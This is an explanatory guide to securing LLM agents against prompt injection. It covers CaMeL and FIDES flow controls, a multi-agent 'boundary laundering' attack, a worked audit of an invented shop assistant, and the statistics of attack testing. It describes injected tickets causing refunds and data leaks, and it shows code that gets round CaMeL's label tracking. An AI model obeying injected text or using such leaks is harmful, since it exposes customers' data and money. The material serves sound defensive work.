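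Operating a computer through its screen is harder to plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such work averaged 41.1 tool calls and 24.2 branches that depended on a model's answer, compared with 4.9 and 1.9 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Untrusted content can influence those answers. If 24 branches each depend on a separate yes or no, the answers can combine in $2^{24}$ ways, nearly 17 million. An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but nobody can review every path through it.

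Models now resist most injections, so a shop might ask whether it still needs this protection. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside firm's 720 attempts against three of its models had all failed in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model reviews the agent's actions. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month he described an attack on the same mode that the security researcher Johann Rehberger says works 80% of the time, though it relied on a malicious file and not on the model obeying injected text. The 720 failures are good evidence about the attacks the firm tried. The redesigned assistant's limits don't depend on which attacks anyone has tried, but they also mean it can no longer do some of the shop's tasks.

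### The work of labelling

Every field needs a label and every tool needs a policy, and one mistake can undo the protection. If a developer marks the delivery note as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database, the planner may read an instruction that a customer typed at checkout.

AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but it depends on knowing the attacks in advance, and the shop won't know them. Their result therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but gives little evidence of how often developers would get them right.

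The shop can label every field as untrusted unless only its own staff or systems can write to it. With four tools, this is perhaps a few days' work, and a forgotten field stays untrusted, so it makes a task fail instead of creating a vulnerability. Kolluri and colleagues think FIDES's two policies are enough in most practical cases. The shop would still have to write its ownership and refund rules, because a label can't express a £100 limit, but it needs those rules under any design. A general-purpose assistant that connects to whatever tools its users choose would require much more work.

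### False answers in permitted fields

The plan for a summary calls no dangerous tool, but the summary may be false. A ticket could make the reader write that a manager has already approved a £100 refund, and the employee, believing it, would issue the refund herself. Costa and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an email contains instructions to make the summary empty. Control-flow integrity holds in both cases because the agent made only the planned calls.

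Narrow answers limit this kind of deception. FIDES can record each answer's type with its label and rank the types by how much information they can carry, with yes or no at the bottom, a choice from a list in the middle, and free text at the top. A policy can then let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while refusing untrusted text. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor can't tell from a single run whether an answer allowed this way was harmless or a leak. The limit also applies to each answer separately, and 20 yes-or-no answers together can distinguish more than a million cases.

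A summary can't be reduced to a yes or no, so the shop can show the original ticket beside it and take facts such as earlier approvals from its own records. For refunds, a false "yes" to the damage question costs the shop at most £100 per order, the same as when a customer lies about a food mixer.

### Leaks through what the program does

Suppose some accounts contain a private staff note about suspected fraud, and the plan sends those customers' refund claims to a person while approving the rest automatically. No message quotes the note, but a customer who waits two days for a small refund can guess that her account has one. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the private data affects what the program does without appearing in anything it sends.

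FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that a program passes along directly. It doesn't prevent implicit flows, where an observer infers information from the order of tool calls, their timing or the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every outside action after the agent had read something private.

CaMeL does track some implicit flows. It blocks a program that sends an email only if a private balance is above some amount. Garby and colleagues found a way round this, shown here with the fraud note:

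```
flagged = True
temp = True
if account.fraud_note: temp = False
if temp: flagged = False
if flagged: send_email(customer, "Hello")
```

If the note exists, `temp` becomes false and is labeled private. The assignment on the fourth line then doesn't run, so `flagged` keeps its original value and its public label. The email goes out and reveals that the note exists. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch it runs, so it doesn't account for the branch it skipped.

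Garby and colleagues found another gap in the code around the interpreter. This code retries a failed program without tracking labels. When the policy blocks or allows an attempt, the outcome can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

An outsider would struggle to exploit the five-line program, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read outsiders' text and is unlikely to produce such an odd program on its own. A dishonest user who can instruct the planner is a greater danger. The redesigned assistant avoids this by using plans reviewed by a person, who can check for branches that depend on private data. The shop can hide the fraud note's effect by also sending a random sample of ordinary claims to staff, though this takes staff time. FlowSeal's content checker returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", which keeps details of protected records out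 of the refusal, although even that one word can reveal something.

For stronger guarantees, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every step passes the labels on. The proof checker Lean has verified their theorem that secrets can't affect public results, even when the agent writes and runs its own code. The theorem doesn't rule out a program leaking something by failing to finish. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

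### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asks a main agent to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The main agent gets the data from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. One database record contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

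The first two agents behave correctly because neither planner reads the record. But the main agent's program pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats the request as coming from its user, reads the hidden instruction, and writes a program that also sends the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

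The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, while the data stays in labelled variables. In tests with five models, attacks on the whole system succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Since separate CaMeL agents stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, the demonstration is stronger evidence of the flaw than these results. It shows exactly how an attacker can get through. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models.

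The shop could make the same mistake with only one assistant. Suppose the shop saves the reader's summary of each ticket as a note on the customer's account, and the database labels all account notes as written by staff. Later, an employee asks the assistant to do whatever the latest note recommends. The planner reads the note as trusted text, including any instruction the customer hid in her ticket. To prevent this, the shop has to store the "untrusted" label with the summary and keep it on every copy.

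## How an audit is carried out, step by step

Before trying any attack, an auditor lists what the assistant can do and who can write the text it reads. This helps the auditor find attack routes that a system diagram is unlikely to show. For example, a customer's hidden instruction can return to the assistant months later inside a staff note.

| Step | Evidence to demand | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
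| 1. Agree scope and permission | Signed permission naming systems, dates and test accounts; written rules on who may do what | A spoken go-ahead from the support team |
| 2. List every component | Code, deployment settings, and the programs that can read each credential | A diagram or an interview |
| 3. Fill in the permission table | Database grants, token scopes, payment settings | Design documents |
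| 4. Record who can write to each input | One complete logged input per task, with an author for every part | The label "internal data" |
| 5. Join the two lists | A row for each writer, task and action | A list of attacks that somebody thought of |
| 6. Find the control on each path | The code or setting that refuses the action | An instruction to the model |
| 7. Test in an isolated copy | The call, the response and the resulting records | A reply in which the model declines |
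| 8. Rate, report, fix and retest | The failed test repeated, and a legitimate request that still works | A task marked "done" |

The support assistant and its audit results are invented for illustration. The results follow from the credentials and code the assistant was first built with, plus a few extra components of the kind auditors find when they take inventory.

### Scope and permission

The owner of each system must give permission to test it. The shop can authorise tests of its own code but not of the courier's servers, and the payment company and the model's provider may set their own conditions. The agreement also names a person who can stop the work, and it requires an auditor who comes across a real customer's data to stop, report it and keep no copy.

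The scope covers two tasks, answering a customer's ticket and summarising a ticket for staff. The shop has rules for customers and staff but none for the courier, whose remarks appear in order records. It now adds a rule that the courier's remarks may report what happened to a parcel but may not trigger any action. The shop should set this rule before the tests because, once it has seen the results, it would be tempted to choose one the assistant already follows.

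Another step is choosing the testers. *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do*, an undated personal account, describes three engineers who spent two weeks attacking their own company's product, which processed documents for financial firms. One of them had built most of the part under test. A builder knows where to look but may still hold the assumption that caused the fault. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European body ETSI, recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them.

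### The inventory

ETSI requires an inventory of assets, including how they connect. At the shop, the support manager lists one model, one set of instructions, four tools and the document store with the returns policy. The manager is answering honestly, but people in interviews can only report what they remember.

The auditor therefore works backwards from each credential. The shop's password store shows that three programs can read the payment key: the assistant, the refund page that staff use, and a nightly script that nobody mentioned. The script retries refunds that timed out, using the amount in a note the assistant wrote. Records of outgoing connections show a parcel-tracking MCP server run by another company. Invoices are also worth checking because they can reveal a second model that a developer tried and never disconnected.

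For each outside tool, the auditor records the version and saves the full description that the model receives, so that the next auditor can spot a changed description. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, a page in ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes attackers altering tools that an organisation already uses, for instance by changing their parameters or descriptions. The saved copy does not reveal every change, because a supplier can change what the tool does on its own servers without changing the description.

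The auditor also asks who can edit the operator's instructions and requests a history of the edits. ETSI recommends keeping this history but, again, does not require it.

### From writers to actions

The auditor takes the first list from the permission table. For the second, the auditor logs one complete input for each task and traces every part of it to the person who wrote it. The auditor finds that customers write tickets, delivery notes and their own names, and that the name field is long enough to hold a sentence. The courier writes remarks. Staff write the returns policy and most account notes, but a note that holds the assistant's summary of a ticket counts as the customer's text.

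An outsider can get text to the model without knowing which ticket will trigger its retrieval. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes attackers who write content to match common queries and place it where an agent's tool will retrieve it.

People who use the system as intended also belong on the list of writers. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent with broad rights over a company's files installs software updates. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider's request is itself the attack, so no instruction has to be hidden in a document.

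Joining the lists is mechanical. Let $H_t$ be the actions that the integration's credentials allow during task $t$, and let $A_{w,t}$ be what writer $w$ may bring about through that task. The paths to investigate are

$$P = \{(w, t, a) : w \text{ can write text that the model reads in } t, \;\; a \in H_t \setminus A_{w,t}\}$$

The shop has two kinds of outside writer (customers and the courier), two tasks and four tools. The original assistant can use every tool in both tasks, which gives 16 combinations of writer, task and tool. In all 16, the credentials allow something that the writer has no right to cause. In one, a courier's remark could lead the assistant to email any address when an employee asks for a summary, an unlikely attack that few people would have thought of in a meeting.

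The sixteen bad results depend on only three credentials (the service account, the payment key and the mail login), so a handful of repairs can close them all. The auditor still has to add two kinds of path by hand: pairs of tools that do more damage together than separately, and routes such as the nightly script, which acts on the model's output without any tool call.

### Finding the control

For each path, the auditor looks for the code or setting that should block the action, then assumes the attacker wrote the model's output. If the action would still go through, the path has no security control. System prompt instructions and the model's training to refuse both fail this test.

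A second model usually fails the test as well, since the same ticket can mislead both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. The auditor records such measures as an extra layer and keeps looking for a control that passes.

A check can also work correctly but miss some of the routes to the data it protects. In *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do*, the product refused a direct request for a report on another user's documents. When the model requested the same report through a function call, the software skipped that check, and the testers obtained reports on documents that weren't theirs. The company fixed this by sending the model's calls through the same authorisation code as everyone else's. The author suspects that the fault is very common,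 which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one product.

The shop has the same fault. The staff refund page enforces the £100 limit, but the assistant's refund tool bypasses that page and contacts the payment company directly. If a developer says in an interview that "refunds are capped", that is true only of refunds made through the page.

### Testing in an isolated copy

The test copy contains invented customers, uses the payment company's test mode, and has a mail server that keeps every message instead of delivering it. Before starting, the auditor compares the copy's permissions with the live system's, because developers often give test systems a different login. If that login has different permissions, the audit results would not describe the live system.

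In the first round, the auditor replaces the model with a short script that outputs the forbidden calls, as in Mellafe Zuvic's LangChain demonstration. The test copy of the system opens a neighbour's account, refunds £101 and then £5,000, and sends an account record to an outside address. Each result takes only one call. The auditor stops at one invented record because copying the rest would prove nothing more.

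In the second round, the auditor puts the model back and sends it misleading tickets to learn whether an outsider can obtain those calls in practice. How many attempts this needs is a statistical question. If the model refuses every ticket, the auditor reports that because it affects how urgent the repair is, but the finding still stands. MITRE (2026) has built code to imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and plans to release it publicly. Such tools could save an auditor time in this round, but they can't supply the shop's £100 rule.

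On the live system, the auditor only reads settings. ETSI requires operators to test before deployment. The engineers in *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do* waited until six months after release, and by then other code depended on a check being missing.

### Severity, and what reversibility does to it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, without giving a scale. The auditor at the shop uses this one:

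- **Critical:** an outsider can cause serious harm that the shop can't undo.
- **High:** an outsider can cause serious harm that the shop can undo only in part.
- **Medium:** the harm is small, or the shop can undo it and reliably notices in time.
- **Low:** the weakness does harm only in combination with another fault.

The auditor estimates likelihood from who can reach a path and how often they can try. A success rate from the second round of tests would be a poor substitute, because it covers only the wordings the auditor happened to use.

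A refund that a ticket triggers when an employee asked only for a summary is rated High, because the assistant as first built pays at once and without limit, and the shop may never recover the money. Suppose the shop then starts holding every refund for 24 hours so that an employee can compare it with its ticket and cancel it if necessary. The auditor tests this by triggering a refund in the test copy. If the employee spots the refund and cancels it before any money moves, the rating drops to Medium. If nobody checks the list within the 24 hours, the rating stays High because the refund is reversible only in theory.

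Reading an account is the worse of the two actions for the shop, because it cannot undo a disclosure with a delay or a cancel button. Developers tend to treat reading as safer because it changes nothing in the database. A tool for changing delivery addresses would fall in between, because the shop can restore the old address until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS-Agentic, starts with a flaw's technical severity and adds to it for ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy, its memory and the reach of its tools. Each trait scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits don't include reversibility, and they describe the agent rather than the particular flaw, so they would do little to separate one finding at the shop from another. A company with 30 agents might use the scores to decide which agent to audit first, but to decide the order of repairs within one agent,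 the auditor needs to ask what the shop can undo.

### The findings

| No. | Path | Affected right | Severity and reasons | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket → order or account tool → service account → reply | A customer may see only her own records | Critical: any customer can try, 40,000 accounts are exposed, and the shop can't undo a disclosure | The database checks a token issued for the ticket's author | A call for a neighbour's record fails; one for her own succeeds |
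| 2 | Ticket or courier's remark → account tool and email tool → any address | Nobody may send customers' details to outsiders | Critical: messages can carry out one account after another, for good | The software takes the recipient from the ticket's record and ignores the model's choice | A call naming an outside address sends nothing there |
| 3 | Ticket → refund tool → payment key | A customer may get back at most £100, on her own order | High: there is no upper limit, and the shop may recover only some of the money | A policy check on owner, card and total, plus a cap at the payment company | £100 passes; £101 fails; of two simultaneous £60 refunds on one order, one fails |
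| 4 | Ticket or courier's remark → request for a summary → refund tool | Neither author may cause a refund through a summary | High: as for 3, and the employee isn't expecting a payment | Summaries run without the refund tool | A £1 refund fails during a summary |
| 5 | Assistant's note → nightly script → payment key | The same £100 limit | High: the script would bypass the policy check in 3 | The script uses the policy check; the shop revokes the old key | The old key no longer works; a note asking for £101 pays nothing |
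| 6 | Any path above → log that names only the service account | None directly | Low: it hides who caused a breach but needs another fault to do harm | The log records the user, the authors of the text, and the call | A colleague traces ten test refunds using the log alone |

Because of the sixth finding, the shop can't tell from its log whether anyone has already exploited the other five, which are still open. It should therefore compare the payment company's records and the sent mail with past tickets straight away. The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has the same problem, where an attacker approves payments through a trusted agent and the logs look legitimate because they carry the agent's name.

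The report also lists the shop's accepted risk that customers may lie about damage to get refunds of up to £100. A named manager signs off on this, with a daily limit on refunds and a review date. If the daily limit is £500, the shop can lose at most £1,000 over an unattended weekend.

### Repair and retest

Credentials come first because the shop can change them quickly. It can have the payment company issue a capped key and revoke the old one within a day. It can also switch off the assistant's email tool and have staff send the replies until finding 2 is closed. The per-customer tokens and the policy check need programming time. *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do* describes a company that had reserved none, so its engineers had to repair serious faults while trying to deliver promised features. The article recommends reserving a few weeks for repairs before the audit begins.

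Someone other than the person who made the repair should run the retest. It includes the original call, variations on it, and a legitimate request. The legitimate request is needed because a refund tool that refuses everything would pass the other two tests.

### Changes that call for a new audit

Few changes require the whole procedure again. What the auditor has to repeat depends on which of the two lists the change affects.

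- **A new tool, a wider scope or a new credential** changes what the assistant can do. The auditor updates the inventory and the permission table and repeats every later step.
- **A new source of text**, such as attachments or a memory of past conversations, changes who can write to the model. The auditor starts again from the list of writers.
- **A new group of users, or a new rule about rights**, leaves the components alone but can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. The join needs redoing.
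- **A changed description of an outside tool** should count as a new tool until somebody has read it.
- **A new model, or new instructions for it**, calls for the tests that use the model. The permission table still holds, unless a new provider also runs tools on its own servers.

ETSI similarly requires a new review of the risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting, and new evaluations of any released model that an organisation intends to use. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The word "major" could mislead, because a one-line change can also invalidate the audit if, for example, a programmer fixes a slow page by giving the assistant an administrator's login.

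Some of the repeated checks can be automated. *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do* describes a team that, after its audit, set up a library of attacks to run automatically at every change to the system prompt, along with tests of function-call authorisation. This adds about 12 minutes to each release and has caught a few faults that would otherwise have reached customers. Automated tests can't detect a new writer, though, so someone has to ask whether there are any.

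### Published criteria

So far the criteria have been the shop's own rules. An auditor can also borrow criteria from elsewhere, most obviously from five sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies issued joint guidance specifically on agents in May 2026. OWASP has a list of ten risks for applications that use language models, updated in August 2026, and OWASP (2025) added a second list for agents after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the first list covers the model as a component inside an application and the second covers it as an actor with tools and memory. The support assistant fits both descriptions.

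The fourth is ATLAS. Its May 2026 release held about 101 techniques, grouped under 16 attacker aims, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. The fifth is ETSI's standard, which began in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and became a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December.

| Source | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Risks of privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability; advice from design to operation | A definition of "low-risk", and any pass mark |
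| OWASP's list for model applications | Ten ranked risks, with references to nine other frameworks | Most of what happens once the model acts across several systems |
| OWASP's list for agents | Hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and other risks of agents | Risks of a model that is only a component |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, named and numbered | What any particular user has a right to do |
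| ETSI | 13 principles from design to disposal, with required and recommended provisions | Agents and tool calls by name; the method of assessment, which is in a companion document |

The best published sentence for an auditor to cite on the shop's most serious fault is in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It lists as a fault any tool that is meant to serve an individual user but reaches other systems through a general, highly privileged identity. Its example is a tool that reads one user's documents with an account that can open everybody's. ETSI requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems go no further than its functions need, and that somebody assess their risk. This requirement is less useful here because the shop's developer could argue that the service account complies, since the next ticket may come from any of 40,000 customers.

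They differ more sharply over whether the shop should use the assistant at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls. Customers' accounts are sensitive on any ordinary reading, so the shop could meet the standard and still go against the guidance, even after making every repair in the table. The auditor can't settle this for the shop, but can explain the conflict in the report to whoever runs the business, alongside the worst loss that could still occur.

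The agencies also recommend the OWASP project and ATLAS for identifying threats, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for model applications concentrate on flaws in language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. The warning fits the OWASP list better than ATLAS, which has entries for agents' tools. For example, MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* closely matches finding 2. It describes an attacker getting an agent to put sensitive data into an ordinary-looking tool call, such as an email. Coverage of defences is patchier. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of countermeasures, has nothing linked to that technique yet, although PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a copy of a neighbouring entry, lists 11 mitigations.

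A report that confuses "privilege compromise" with privilege escalation could lead a manager to think that a breach has taken place. The agencies use "privilege compromise" to mean that an agent has gained more access than its function needs, which was true of the shop's assistant from the day it was installed. Under the auditor's definition, privilege escalation occurs only when somebody causes an action they had no right to cause.

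An auditor also should not copy severity from OWASP's ranking. Three-quarters of the weight in the 2026 list comes from a practitioner vote and one quarter from incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* in Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims never noticed the attacks or if practitioners overrated the risk. Finding 2 is still critical for this shop because of what its mail login can do.

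Categories also overlap. The injected refund meets Microsoft's short definitions of the first three entries in the agent list: goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse. *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do* reports that many of its most interesting findings fitted no single OWASP category. The number of categories covered is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone has examined a system.

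### When the paperwork is in order

Critics say checklists reward paperwork, and the published criteria partly support them. Many of ETSI's provisions call for documents, such as a training programme, a disclosure policy, a recovery plan and an audit trail. The AI Standards Hub promotes the standard partly because it will make evidence for audits easier to produce. Paperwork also has commercial value, since the company in *The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do* found that a documented audit reassured its customers. The documents would have reassured them whether or not the repairs worked.

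The lists are worth keeping. The shop forgot about its nightly script, and a requirement to keep an inventory would prompt somebody to look for it. Contrary to the objection, Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary are the ones who overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". That is a consultancy's experience, not a measurement, but it fits the case of the courier's remark, which nobody at the shop had a name for.

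The trouble lies in what earns the tick, and an auditor can change that by rewriting each criterion as something that could fail:

- "Permissions are limited to what the function needs" becomes: log in with the assistant's credentials while it handles one customer's ticket, and try to open another customer's account.
- "The organisation keeps an inventory" becomes: pick five credentials from the password store and check that the inventory lists every program that can read them.

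The unanswered refund proposal already tests the criteria on human approval in this way, and tracing refunds through the log tests those on logging. All of these tests take longer than reading a policy, so the auditor may have to sample, starting with the paths rated Critical. Documents are still useful as claims to check. If the shop produces an access review that a manager signed last month, but the £101 refund still goes through, finding 3 stays open.

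## What attack tests can and cannot show

When a script requests a £101 refund in the test copy of the shop's assistant, the software either pays or refuses, so one attempt is enough. Tests with misleading tickets are less conclusive because the model's output varies. If 50 of them fail to mislead the assistant, the auditor still has to work out whether the model is hard to mislead or the tickets were badly written.

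### Requests, payments and losses

An attack test can measure how often the model requests a forbidden action, how often the system carries it out, and how much damage follows. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 tickets that each contain an instruction to refund £500, and the model requests the refund 30 times. The attack success rate for the model alone is 3%. The shop's original software pays all 30, so the rate for the whole system is also 3%. On the live system, the shop would lose £15,000. With a policy check that refuses refunds above £100, the model still makes 30 requests, but the system's rate and the loss are both zero.

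The damage can also change while both rates stay the same. If an attacker uses each ticket to request £80 and the check allows it, 30 successes cost the shop £2,400. If the attacker requests other people's accounts and the software provides them, 30 successes expose 30 customers, which the shop can't undo. A published rate of 3% could describe any of these results, so an auditor first has to find out what the researchers counted.

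### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced the benchmark behind many published rates, including those for SEAGENT and Progent. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, all filled with invented data. A single test has four steps:

1. The benchmark pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. At the bank, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.
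2. The software plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could have written it and the agent will read it, such as inside the bill.
3. The agent works on the task with simulated tools, which change the simulated data.
4. Ordinary code inspects the result. One function checks whether the agent finished the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted.

The first version paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. For the office, Slack, travel and banking tasks in turn, that gives

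$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

The 629 cases therefore contain only 27 different attacker goals. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo's attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, so it measures the whole system. Unless researchers add a defence, the simulated tools carry out the model's calls, so the model's rate is the same as the system's.

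Debenedetti and colleagues score with code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a second model acting as judge. The choice of scorer can change the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of many models, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while fixed checks counted 15.4%. Either figure could be wrong, because code misses any harm that nobody wrote a check for, and a judge may report harm where there is none.

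A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is not capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. AgentDojo can check for this by giving the model the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. It also reports how many user tasks the agent finishes with and without attacks, which helps identify agents that are safe only because they stop working on the user's task.

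### What the benchmark leaves out

AgentDojo assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker's text arrives only through tools, so it has no case like the customer who simply asks for her neighbour's account. It can't test the shop's £100 limit either. Its scoring ignores the size of the loss, so getting an agent to send a colleague a malicious link and getting it to empty a bank account each count as one success.

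The attacker's goal is also usually separate from the user's task, as when an agent asked to pay a bill sends money elsewhere. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies attacks that leave the task in place and tamper with a decision inside it. At the shop, when an employee asks the assistant to refund a broken dish, a courier's remark might give a plausible but false reason for refunding a different card. The benchmark has 1,343 attacks, each relying on one type of reason. Within each case, the task, the location of the planted text and the harmful outcome stay fixed, so a difference in results can be traced to the reason given.

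A model trained to ignore stray commands may still act on a false reason, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that the model resists attacks that supply one. A policy check that allows refunds only to the original card blocks a refund to any other card, whether or not a false remark leads the model to request one.

### How much a clean result proves

Let $p$ be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance of no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

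$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

ScopeGate blocked 48 prepared attacks. With no successes in 48 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate, $p$, is about 6%. Lowering $p$ below 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes. If one attack succeeds, the auditor needs about 475 attempts in total to support the same claim.

Papers use slightly different formulas. For no successes in 40 runs, the formula above gives an upper limit of 7.2%. *DefenseComposer* (2026) gives 8.8%, mainly because it uses a two-sided interval, which requires more confidence in the upper limit.

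By the same formula, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An auditor who makes 100 such attempts against the same assistant therefore has about a 37% chance of seeing no success.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. In practice, success rates differ widely between kinds of attack. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested ten kinds of injection on several older models, with 20 trials of each kind on the main models. Against the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, one kind succeeded 70% of the time and six others never did. The 95% interval for the pooled rate runs from 14.6% to 25.5%, and almost none of the ten individual rates fall within it. An attacker who can see the results will keep using the kind that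 works, so 70% is the more relevant figure.

Repeating a test may add almost no evidence. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did with 13 models on AgentDojo. At that setting, 300 runs of one ticket are closer to one trial than to 300. Repeating a call to ScopeGate also adds little, because its fixed code always gives the same answer. Its 48 attacks are better evidence about the 48 faults they tested for than about a general failure rate.

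Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how far off the assumption of independent attempts can be. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, without extra safeguards, the figure was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached that level by about the eighth. The slower rise suggests that some test scenarios were far harder to break than others. Quoting only the first-attempt rate would have badly understated the danger here, though using it to calculate the risk of repeated attempts as if they were independent would have overstated it.

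An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do better than one who makes independent guesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to retrained models, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the 12 were originally published with attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two prompt-based defences that had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones.

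Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they held that a test should measure the defence rather than the attacker's budget. Someone trying to get £80 from a shop might not spend that much. But finding an attack is the expensive part, and once someone publishes it, others can copy it for free.

Later work supports the demand for adaptive testing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached the same conclusion from its own experiments on hijacking agents. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with British and American government testers and several AI companies, in which people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. More encouragingly, recent models resist much longer attacks than the defences of 2025 did.

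### Results for recent models

The following rates come from the companies' own tests. The Decoder reports the rates for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports those for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores for resisting attacks, so the table shows 100% minus each score.

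| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 scenarios with a browser agent | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct attacks through chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Indirect attacks through tools and outside content | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Direct attacks | 0.01% |
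| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, so Opus 5 is a substantial improvement on its predecessor. Readers can't use the table to rank the two companies, however, because the attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent and typical of real use, the result of zero would not rule out a true rate of 2.3%.

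The direct figure for GPT-5.6 Sol needs particular care because OpenAI produced those attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to write injections, and had already used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of attack discovered by an early GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large drop, but a rate below 10% could still be far above the 0.05% average. For an assistant that reads delivery notes and couriers' remarks, the relevant figure is the indirect rate, which is about 75 times as high as the direct rate.

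A model can also do well on every existing benchmark and then fail a new one. The security company PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single reproducible success would refute a claim that the model is immune.

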